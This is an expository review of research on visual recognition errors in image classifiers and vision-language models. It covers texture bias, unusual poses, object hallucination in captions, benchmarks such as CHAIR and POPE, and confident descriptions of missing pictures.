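Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, training the finished model a little further on 600 ORIC-style questions about other COCO pictures. The model answered each question eight times, writing out its reasoning each time. Each answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format, and training made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average for that question. Its benchmark score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. The original model scored 78.5 when asked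 to reason step by step.

The improvement carried over to 200 questions from AMBER, another test for invented content, where the score rose from 87.5 to 90.5. On 200 questions about visual illusions and figures, the score hardly changed. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, not with one fine-tuned on 600 ordinary questions, so practice with yes-or-no questions may account for some of the gain.

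Most of the gain came from questions about absent objects. The model correctly answered no to 89.8% of these, up from 84.7%. For objects that were present but unexpected, the share it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%, so it still missed about a quarter of them.

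## Unusual surfaces, outlines and viewpoints

Shane's orange sheep, which were labeled as flowers, are a different problem from sheep in kitchens. An orange sheep can stand in an ordinary meadow, so the animal's appearance is a more likely cause of the error than its setting. Similarly, a bus on its side may lie on an ordinary road with all its parts intact, but few training photographs show a bus from that angle.

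### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a photograph of a cat the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a method that keeps the outlines of one picture and replaces its surface patterns with those of another. People still see a cat. ResNet-50, the ImageNet classifier from the background tests, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Its next guesses were the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan, so no cat was among its top three. (The CNNs of the title are convolutional neural networks, the type that Krizhevsky and colleagues built.)

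Texture here means a pattern that looks much the same throughout, such as fur or skin. For manufactured objects, the researchers often used many copies side by side, such as a crowd of bottles for "bottle texture". They made 1,280 hybrids from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories. Four ImageNet classifiers had labeled all the original pictures correctly, so neither the objects nor the textures were hard to recognize on their own. Ten people saw each hybrid for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not favor shape or texture.

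To score the answers, Geirhos and colleagues counted the hybrids on which the answer matched the shape ($n_s$) and those on which it matched the texture ($n_t$):

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 96%. The networks ranged from 17% for VGG-16 to 43% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22%.

Networks may rely on texture because it is often enough for the training task. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't relate one patch to another, so it can't use the outline of anything bigger than a patch. The right label was still among its top five for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Texture is thus a shortcut, like the scenery in the sheep example. If fur alone usually separates a cat from an elephant, training does little to make a network learn the outline as well.

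### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias excludes pictures on which the network's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose network A's answers match the shape on 80 of 100 hybrids and the texture on the other 20, while network B's match the shape on 8, the texture on 2 and neither on 90. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although B recognizes the shape or texture in only 10 hybrids.

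*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured shape bias of convolutional networks depends on which answers they are allowed to give. When the networks could choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they named the shape on 4% of the 2018 hybrids and the texture on 21%, on average. This gives a shape bias of about 16%, based on only a quarter of the pictures, because the networks named neither the shape nor the texture on the rest. Limiting the same networks to a short list of answers for the same pictures, as in the original scoring, raised the averages to 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which gives a shape bias of about 40%.

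Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. Kim and colleagues point to a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is barely visible. They had 88 people name the shapes and textures in such pictures and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People could name nearly all the textures before the mixing, so style transfer seems to have made many of them unrecognizable. Some of the people's 96% may therefore reflect textures they could not identify rather than a preference for shape.

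The shape-bias ratio can also rise when a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues rounded the weights of several networks more and more coarsely, from 32 bits to 2. On a cleaner set of test pictures, the networks gradually lost their ability to recognize both shapes and textures, but their shape bias on the 2018 hybrids still rose.

### Training on repainted pictures

If textures are an easy way to solve ImageNet, then removing the useful ones should force a network to learn something else. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that a lemur kept its outline but lost the texture of its fur. They then took a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs and trained it further on only the repainted ones, which raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

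This network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on photographs and repainted pictures together, and then on photographs alone, brought accuracy back to 76.7%, slightly above the original. The network with the 81% shape bias was also more accurate on pictures with noise and most other distortions, but less accurate on blurred ones.

So the network's design doesn't prevent it from using shape. It is less clear whether repainting teaches it to recognize whole shapes. Because shape bias is a ratio, it would also rise if the network only learned to ignore misleading textures.

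### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, not just the object. In the elephant-skinned cat, elephant skin also covers the background, which was plain white. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that this gives texture far more space than shape. They argue that this alone will make networks that add up evidence from all over the picture lean toward texture. They also suspect that the icons nudged people toward shape, because the icons were themselves silhouettes.

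In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found support for the objection about space. They removed the texture from the background of the hybrids and left it on the object. Across 86 networks, this raised shape bias substantially, about as much as training a network on repainted pictures does. The networks were unchanged, so the extra shape bias came from the pictures.

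Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, built their hybrids from computer models of 100 objects in ten categories. They rendered each object from 12 angles and covered every view with 100 different textures on a black background. One version of each picture showed only a flat, textured outline. The other kept the shading and the shadows that one part of the object casts on another, both of which style transfer tends to lose.

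Kim and colleagues test shape and texture in separate pictures instead of mixing them. Each picture shows a category that people can recognize by that cue alone, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right label first among all its labels, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Shape's share is the average shape score divided by the sum of the average shape and texture scores.

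Here is how an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did on each set:

| Test pictures | Shape's share |
|---|---|
| Style-transfer hybrids, texture everywhere | 22% |
| Separate shape and texture pictures | 51% |
| Textured outlines on black | 56% |
| Textured objects with shading, on black | 69% |

The second row uses a different formula and involves no conflict between cues, so it doesn't show which cue the network would follow if they conflicted. Even without that row, the range is wide. "ResNet-50 prefers texture" fairly described the network's answers on the 2018 hybrids, but it isn't a fixed fact about the network.

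### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue against testing networks with conflicting cues, because such a test shows which cue is more conspicuous, not which one the network depends on. They instead weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shape of smaller parts, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter reduced texture while mostly sparing edges, and conversion to gray removed color. Twenty people and a dozen networks labeled 800 pictures from 16 categories, and the people again had a fifth of a second per picture.

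The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

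ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the small parts were broken up, but only a fifth when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Those measures are not on a common scale, but leaving half the texture in place doesn't really test how a network performs without it. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments weaken cues without fully removing them, and that they leave artifacts.

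Comparing networks with people avoids part of this difficulty, because both saw the same altered pictures. When the pictures were smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. So this network depended on texture more than people do, though it depended even more on local shape.

The two ResNet-50 rows have the same design, so comparing them shows the effect of training. More varied training pictures, stronger safeguards against overfitting and longer training more than doubled the accuracy the network kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle. EfficientNet, another convolutional design, still did badly on the shuffled pictures, so newer methods don't always help. In the same study, the features networks relied on also varied with subject matter. Networks trained on satellite pictures depended much more on texture, and those trained on medical pictures on color.

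The last column doesn't rule out color as a cause of the misreading of the orange sheep. A network can handle gray pictures well and still misread an orange sheep, because a gray picture has no color information while an orange sheep has misleading color information.

### The same pieces in a different order

Recognizing an animal from its overall form requires identifying both local shapes, such as an ear or a trunk, and how they fit together. Doshi and colleagues isolated this second ability with visual anagrams. They had an image generator produce sets of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two pictures contain the same pieces, so they differ only in arrangement.

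A pair counts as correct only if the network labels both pictures correctly. With nine possible animals, random guessing gets both right 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, this score can't go up just because a network gets worse at recognizing textures.

ResNet-50 got 17% of the pairs right, and a vision transformer trained on labeled pictures got 24%. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, got 78% with a transformer of the same size, although its ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same (75%, against 76% for the transformer trained on labeled pictures). Two networks can therefore label ordinary photographs equally well but differ greatly in how well they use the arrangement of parts. The best networks scored close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

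The small patterns that form where two pieces meet don't seem to be enough for a network to solve the anagrams. Networks restricted to small patches can detect these patterns but not the whole animal, and they got between 1% and 6% of the pairs right.

Doshi and colleagues also experimented on DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabeled pictures, which got 61% of the pairs right. A transformer combines information from different patches of the picture at each layer. When the researchers limited each patch to information from nearby patches in the middle layers, the score fell sharply. When they blocked the nearby patches instead and left the distant ones, the score hardly changed. This is good evidence that the network used relations between distant parts of the animal.

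Networks trained on repainted pictures had a much higher shape bias, but little or no advantage on the anagrams. They seem to have learned mostly to discount texture, not to put the parts together. On Cutler and colleagues' textured outlines, training on photographs and repainted pictures together raised ResNet-50's shape bias only from 56% to 58%. The jump from 22% to 81% was for a network whose further training included no photographs, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, training on repainted pictures looks much less effective outside the kind of picture it was designed for.

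Networks that did well on the anagrams were also less easily misled by backgrounds. Doshi and colleagues ran all 86 networks on Xiao and colleagues' pictures with swapped backgrounds and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two scores, where 1 is a perfect match. For shape bias, the correlation was only 0.32. This suggests that errors in odd settings and on odd surfaces come partly from the same weakness. It doesn't prove that seeing the whole object protects a network from a strange background, since better training could improve both scores.

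### Outlines and the gap with people

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) turned pictures of everyday objects into line drawings, broke the lines into short fragments, and removed up to 88% of the fragments. Fifty people chose which of 12 categories each picture showed, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. With 35% of the fragments left, people were still right half the time.

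Most networks, like people, did well on the complete outlines. When the outlines were broken into fragments, most of the networks that had to answer with their existing labels scored barely above chance. Even after the researchers trained a new final step on 120 fragmented pictures, each added fragment helped the networks much less, on average, than it helped people. The main exception was GPT-4o, an OpenAI VLM from 2024, which, without any extra training, did almost as well as people. The test pictures were not yet public, so GPT-4o could not have learned the answers from them.

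Lonnqvist and colleagues compared over 1,000 networks to see what distinguished the more accurate ones. The number of training pictures mattered most; its correlation with accuracy was 0.81. The amount of computation per picture mattered less, and the type of architecture relatively little. Only networks trained on around 5 billion pictures began to approach human accuracy.

This helps explain the other results. ResNet-50 learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from much larger web collections and perform most like people in the shuffling and anagram tests. Studying only ResNet-50 or only GPT-4o could lead to opposite conclusions about whether neural networks recognize shapes, each correct for the network studied.

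Size doesn't fully explain the gains. The better-trained ResNet-50 improved without a new architecture, and larger collections also differ in content. The web is full of cartoons, logos and silhouettes, which ImageNet mostly lacks. A network trained on millions of drawings may do well on outlines because it has seen similar images, rather than because it has learned a more general way to recognize shapes. The experiments so far don't separate these two explanations very well.

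The dispute over texture does not remove the gap between people and ordinary classifiers. On the textured outlines of Cutler and colleagues, five networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%, while people named the shape 87% of the time. The tests differed because the researchers told people to name the shape, while the networks got no instructions and could have responded to the texture instead. But even if every texture answer is counted as a correct shape answer, the networks reach only about 62%. They named neither on more than a third of the pictures, which is a failure of recognition rather than a preference for one cue.

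With shading, the networks improved to 46% and people to 92%. The networks were all image classifiers that had finished their training on ImageNet, so we can't assume current VLMs would score the same.

Cutler and colleagues also tested whether the network lacked information about shape or merely underused it. They took the best of the five, a vision transformer, and retrained only its final step, which turns the features into labels. Its accuracy on the shaded objects rose from 62% to over 95%, so the features already carried plenty of information about shape that the original final step used poorly. However, the retraining used the same 100 objects as the test, and most of the test pictures were also training pictures, so the network may have learned to recognize, for example, the ten particular elephants in the set rather than elephants in general.

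### Turning the object around

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested objects with normal surfaces at odd angles. They bought detailed computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, and placed each on a plain background. In ordinary upright views, Google's Inception-v3 classifier labeled 83% of the pictures correctly. The researchers then rotated each object at random in all three dimensions and moved it to random positions in front of the camera. For the typical object, the classifier was right 3% of the time in these pictures.

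That error rate includes pictures a person could not read, because the random positions could leave an object far away and tiny, or partly outside the frame. The classifier was right much more often when the object was close to the camera, so size explains some of the errors. Rotation also matters, since in an additional test the classifier did far better on ball-like objects, which look similar from every side.

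Alcorn and colleagues started from poses the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time. Tipping the object forward or backward to a random angle caused an error 83% of the time, while sliding it sideways caused one 42% of the time. Among 100 random changes to the forward tilt, the smallest that caused an error was typically only about 8 degrees.

The errors carried over to other networks. Alcorn and colleagues collected poses that Inception-v3 had mislabeled with high confidence and showed them to YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO instead of ImageNet. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of them, on average. In one of the worst cases, it recognized the school bus as a bus in all 36 ordinary views but in only 4 of the 1,350 poses that had fooled Inception-v3. Inception-v3 also failed on real photographs of overturned vehicles, found on the web, and on frames from the researchers' own videos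 of a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, filmed from odd angles.

People took most of the photographs in ImageNet and COCO from a standing position, and few show objects in unusual poses, such as an overturned bus. Adding such poses to the training set helped AlexNet recognize the objects it was trained on, but helped much less with other objects of the same kind. When Alcorn and colleagues trained it on unusual poses of 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same categories, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%.

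Cutler and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. After they retrained all of their vision transformer on familiar views only, it recognized shaded objects from unfamiliar angles 99% of the time. The test used the same 100 objects as the training, though. The transformer, a much stronger network than AlexNet, may have learned something more general, but testing that would require objects it had never seen.

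Their experiment also suggests that people and networks use shading differently. Shown only a flat outline, people were right 95% of the time when the object faced them or stood in profile, and 85% when it faced away. Adding shading raised their accuracy on the unfamiliar, away-facing views to 94% but left it unchanged on the familiar ones. For the five networks, before any retraining, shading raised accuracy by 12 points on the familiar views and 8 points on the unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern, most useful when it resembles the training photographs. The human results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because people had little room to improve on the familiar views. The networks had plenty of room to improve on both, so the same limit is less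 likely to explain their results.

### Unusual poses with more time to look

Alcorn and colleagues' study had no direct comparison with people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made one in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without backgrounds, and offered one right and one wrong label for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

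Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise immediately followed each picture to cut short further processing. All 24 later answered with no time limit, and took about 2 seconds per picture.

| Viewing time | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |

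Rotating objects did not reduce people's accuracy when they had enough time, but it lowered their accuracy by 20 points when they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds. Recognizing a rotated object therefore seems to require processing that a glance does not allow. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may need time to accumulate evidence, to send signals back and forth between visual areas, or to move the eyes across the object. Their experiment does not show which of these matters most.

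Five strong image classifiers scored 99.6% on the upright pictures and 67.1% on the rotated ones, close to the score of people who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds. But Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors matched each other's much better than they matched people's, after allowing for agreement by chance. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). All five classifiers mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose overall shape resembles a lampshade but whose fine markings helped the networks identify it.

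The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues used another classifier, a version of EfficientNet, to pick the poses, and made sure that it had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures, although it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers scored 80% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54% on those it got wrong, so they would have scored about 76% on a more natural mix. That would still be more than 20 points below the score of people with unlimited time.

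The VLMs of 2024 varied enormously on the rotated pictures:

| Model | Rotated pictures correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

All the models scored over 90% on the upright pictures. On the others, Google's two Gemini models matched people who had unlimited time, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing. SigLIP, which matches pictures with text rather than generating answers, scored 84.0%, so a fairly good result does not require a large language model.

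Ollikka and colleagues consider several explanations for Gemini's success. A VLM reads both labels, so it may be able to check each one against the picture, much as a person might look again after seeing the word "stretcher". An ordinary classifier can't do this, because it computes the same scores whatever the two options are. But GPT-4o and Claude also had both labels, and they did worse. Gemini may instead have trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of rotated objects. The computer models of the objects were also available online, so some may have been in its training data. Google had published too little about that data to decide between these explanations.

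## Captions that name what is usually there

A captioner can recognize most of a scene correctly and still add an object that isn't there, because it chooses each word based on both the picture and the words it has already written. When the picture gives only weak evidence, the earlier words can determine the next one.

Suppose a captioner has written "a man sitting at a" for a photograph of a man at a piano, and suppose "table" follows those words 60 times as often as "piano" in the training captions. If the piano is in plain view, the picture might favor "piano" by 200 to 1, and "piano" wins by about 3 to 1. If most of the piano is in shadow, the picture might favor it by only 3 to 1, and "table" wins by 20 to 1. A real decoder doesn't separate the two sources of evidence so neatly, but it makes a similar error, writing a fluent sentence about a table that isn't in the picture.

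Once the captioner has generated "A man sitting at a", it can do little but name something, because the sentence needs a noun. Ending the caption at "A man sitting" would have been safe.

Training doesn't prepare a captioner well for its own mistakes. As Dai, Grandic and Macbeth (2019) explain in *Linguistic Variation and Anomalies in Comparisons of Human and Machine-Generated Image Captions*, a captioner in training receives a picture and the start of a caption that a person wrote, such as "A cat is eating", and learns to predict the next word, "food". In use, it has to continue from the words it has already produced, which may be wrong.

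### Borrowed captions

In *Language Models for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) tested a recurrent captioner much like Karpathy and Li's on 20,244 COCO pictures. They found that 60.3% of its captions repeated a training caption word for word, compared with 4.8% of captions written by people.

They also tested how well copying alone would do. For each picture, a program found the 90 most similar training pictures, pooled their 450 captions and picked one that shared many phrases with the others. This method scored 26.0 on BLEU, against 25.7 for the recurrent captioner. Crowd workers judged 27.6% of the copied captions at least as good as a person's, compared with 29.0% for the recurrent captioner. Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*, give a lower figure of 21.6% for copied captions, against 27.3%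 for more advanced systems.

Copying works because people take similar photographs, so it should work less well on unusual ones. Devlin and colleagues checked this by comparing the 20% of test pictures most like the training pictures with the 20% least like them. The captioners they tested included a pipeline with a separate detector, language model and ranker, the design that Nushi and colleagues later examined.

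| Captioner | BLEU, most similar pictures | BLEU, least similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Copying program | 33.2 | 18.4 |
| Recurrent | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Pipeline | 29.9 | 20.9 |

The recurrent captioner lost 13 BLEU points on unusual pictures, almost as many as the copying program, while the pipeline lost 9. People may describe unusual pictures in more varied words, which would lower BLEU for any captioner, but that alone may not explain why the pipeline lost less. According to the *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), copied captions also became more generic as pictures became less like the training pictures.

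But a familiar sentence can easily be too specific. Dai and colleagues ran a later captioner on 40,504 COCO pictures, and it described 29 of them as "A woman sitting on a bed with a teddy bear", many of them wrongly. That sentence appears 11 times in the training captions. Only 12.3% of this captioner's captions were exact copies of training captions, but about a quarter reached the 50-token limit, often with strings of periods or repeated phrases, and could hardly have matched one.

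### Repairing one part at a time

Any of the pipeline's three parts could cause a wrong caption. Nushi and colleagues had crowd workers correct each part's output for 1,000 pictures, then had workers rate the resulting captions.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Correct the detector's list of words | 68.0% |
| Remove senseless or clumsy sentences from the language model's output | 59.3% |
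| Choose the best of the ranker's top ten sentences | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The largest single gain came from a better final check, in which the ranker compares finished sentences with the picture. In one case, the detector gave "blender" a low score for a picture without a blender, but the language model still used the word in a sentence, and the ranker chose that sentence.

The table probably understates how much the language model contributes to errors on unusual pictures. Workers could delete the language model's sentences but not write new ones, and for 19.2% of the pictures, most workers found no good caption among the top ten. For one picture, the detector correctly listed "horse", but the scene was unlikely and none of the language model's sentences described it.

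Workers also judged, without seeing the picture, whether a sentence made sense. Nushi and colleagues give "A cat playing a video game" as an example of a sentence that doesn't, though it would be the right caption for a photograph of a cat playing one. A repair that makes captions more plausible in general can therefore remove the correct caption for a strange picture.

### Counting invented objects

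Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of object hallucination called CHAIR. It has a per-object and a per-caption version:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The per-object rate is the share of objects named in captions that are not in the pictures, and the per-caption rate is the share of captions that name at least one such object. Suppose one caption names a cat, a chair and a table, but the picture has no table, and a second caption names two objects that are both present. The per-object rate is then 1/5 and the per-caption rate is 1/2. An object counts as present if it appears in COCO's object labels for the picture or in any of the captions people wrote for it. Both rates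 cover only 80 kinds of object, so they would miss a caption that named a piano that isn't in the picture.

In 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions, the captioners in the study named an object that was not in the picture. For nearly all of them, the object most commonly invented was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "top". Invented objects came late in the caption, on average at the sixth word of nine, after the earlier words had narrowed the choice.

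Naming one absent object could also lead a captioner to name another. An invented dog, for example, could lead to an invented frisbee. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked one captioner from using words for absent objects and compared its new captions with the originals. The words that came after an invented object in the original differed 47.3% of the time.

To separate errors of vision from errors of wording, researchers trained one network to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict each word from the earlier words alone. One captioner produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The picture-only network predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only network's top prediction was "fork". Across several versions of one captioner, those that named more absent objects made errors more like those of the words-only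 network. This is only a correlation among a few related networks, but it is consistent with generating captions word by word.

When the test captions paired objects that never appeared together in the training captions, 11.3% of this captioner's captions included an invented object, up from 8.4%.

The usual caption scores did little to discourage captioners from inventing objects. CIDEr works much like BLEU but gives distinctive phrases more weight. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87 on CIDEr, although there was no bench, while "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54. Training a captioner to maximize CIDEr increased the share of captions with an invented object in three of five designs, left it unchanged in one and slightly reduced it in another. In the worst case, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while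 that share rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Researchers still rely on these scores. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2025), Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues tested them on thousands of machine-written captions, each paired with a human-corrected version. BLEU-4 scored the corrected version higher 49.8% of the time and CIDEr 54.3%, both close to chance. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare a caption with the picture, scored the corrected version higher 80.8% of the time.

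### Asking yes or no

CHAIR is awkward to use with VLMs because the result depends heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for "a short caption", and 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description", the figure was 62.7%. The descriptions were longer, which left more room for errors, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%.

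They therefore designed POPE, the yes-or-no test that the ORIC experiments built on. It has six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. One version picks the absent objects at random, another picks the most common objects in the dataset, and a third picks objects that usually appear with those in the picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene, and warns that the way a program extracts the yes or no can affect the results.

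LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions in the random version, so it was right only 54% of the time. Later models are far better. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, tested 17 open VLMs, and three of them show the range fairly well. The first three columns of figures give the share of absent objects that a model reported as present:

| Model | Random objects | Common objects | Usual companions | Present objects missed |
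|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% | 15.3% | 24.1% | 6.5% |

All 17 models wrongly reported usual companions of the pictured objects more often than random objects. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the companion version of POPE as a test of language priors, meaning expectations learned from text. But a snowy slope can suggest skis as easily as the word "snowboard" can, so POPE doesn't separate the influence of words from the influence of the background. The last column shows that a model can report fewer absent objects partly by answering "no" more often.

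Many of POPE's labels are wrong. Two people relabeled the pictures for Neuhaus and Hein and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers should have been "no", for example where COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle. Another 13.8% were ambiguous. With corrected labels, PaliGemma2-3B missed 9.9% of the objects that were present and InternVL2.5-26B missed 1.0%. Most models' false reports of random objects nearly doubled, while their false reports of usual companions fell slightly. The real gap between the two is therefore smaller than the table shows.

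These errors matter for interpreting the best scores. Across the whole test, a perfect observer would disagree with about 5.5% of the original answers, plus some of the roughly 9% that are ambiguous. Wrong labels may therefore account for much of what GPT-5 and the other VLMs in the ORIC experiments appeared to get wrong on POPE. *SpecLook* (2026) reports a similar case, in which 234 of the POPE answers its system gave after a single view of the picture were marked wrong. The corrected labels made 137 of those answers right and removed 41 as ambiguous, which left 56 errors and an accuracy of 98.0%. The system's overall accuracy may be lower, because that figure covers only the questions for which it accepted its first answer.

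POPE is now too easy to distinguish reliably between the best models. It also requires only yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't test whether a model that has to finish a sentence about a man sitting at something will name an object that isn't there. A model with a good POPE score may therefore still invent objects in a long description.

### Describing pictures that do not exist

Removing the picture shows how much a VLM can produce from words alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, from birds and license plates to chest X-rays. They did not mention that the picture was missing, so the right response was to point this out. Asadi and colleagues call a confident description of a nonexistent picture a mirage.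 They used GPT-5 as the judge and counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty.

On average, the models gave such answers more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than in their interfaces for programmers, but the difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

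The researchers then ran four models on six visual benchmarks with and without the pictures. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy came from lucky guesses, because most questions were multiple choice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 was right 76% of the time with pictures and 48% without. Guessing would give 25%, so GPT-5.1 kept 23 of the 51 points it had scored above chance, or 45%. The results varied by model. On a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 69% to 32% without the pictures.

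Much of the rest comes from clues in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the leading VLMs and radiologists, so many of the answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions.

None of this proves that VLMs ignore the pictures they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does. They removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture, about three quarters of the total. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1 was right 67% of the time with the pictures, so it clearly used them. On the 240 remaining microscopy questions it was right only 15% of the time, below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options. All three models had answered these questions wrongly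 from the words alone, so GPT-5.1 may often have kept to the answer the words suggested even with the picture available, though a gap of 5 points on 240 questions is weak evidence.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open VLMs. They asked each question with and without its picture. They labeled the answer given with the picture as mirage-like if both answers were the same and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if the answer without the picture expressed uncertainty or an inability to answer. They also reworded the questions slightly and kept pairs in which the same picture and nearly the same question led to one answer of each kind.

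They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Probes trained on these pairs using the main flow of information between layers classified 57–75% of new answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the text of the answers got 45–67% right and did worse than the probes in each comparison. Other probes, which used the difference between the runs with and without the picture, reached 97%, but this result is less impressive because the run without the picture had also determined the label.

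Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages occur because the model answers from clues in the question, and others because it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist. Their main evidence is that the probes generally worked best on a set of short radiology questions. In the smaller of the two models, the wording of those questions made the correct answer less probable on average, whereas the wording of the other two benchmarks made it more probable. Clues in the text therefore seem unlikely to explain the radiology mirages.

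The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's internal numbers to see whether its answers would change. The labels are also uncertain, because a model can give the same answer twice by first guessing correctly and then seeing that answer in the picture. If the hypothesis is right, removing clues from the questions would prevent only some of the mirages.

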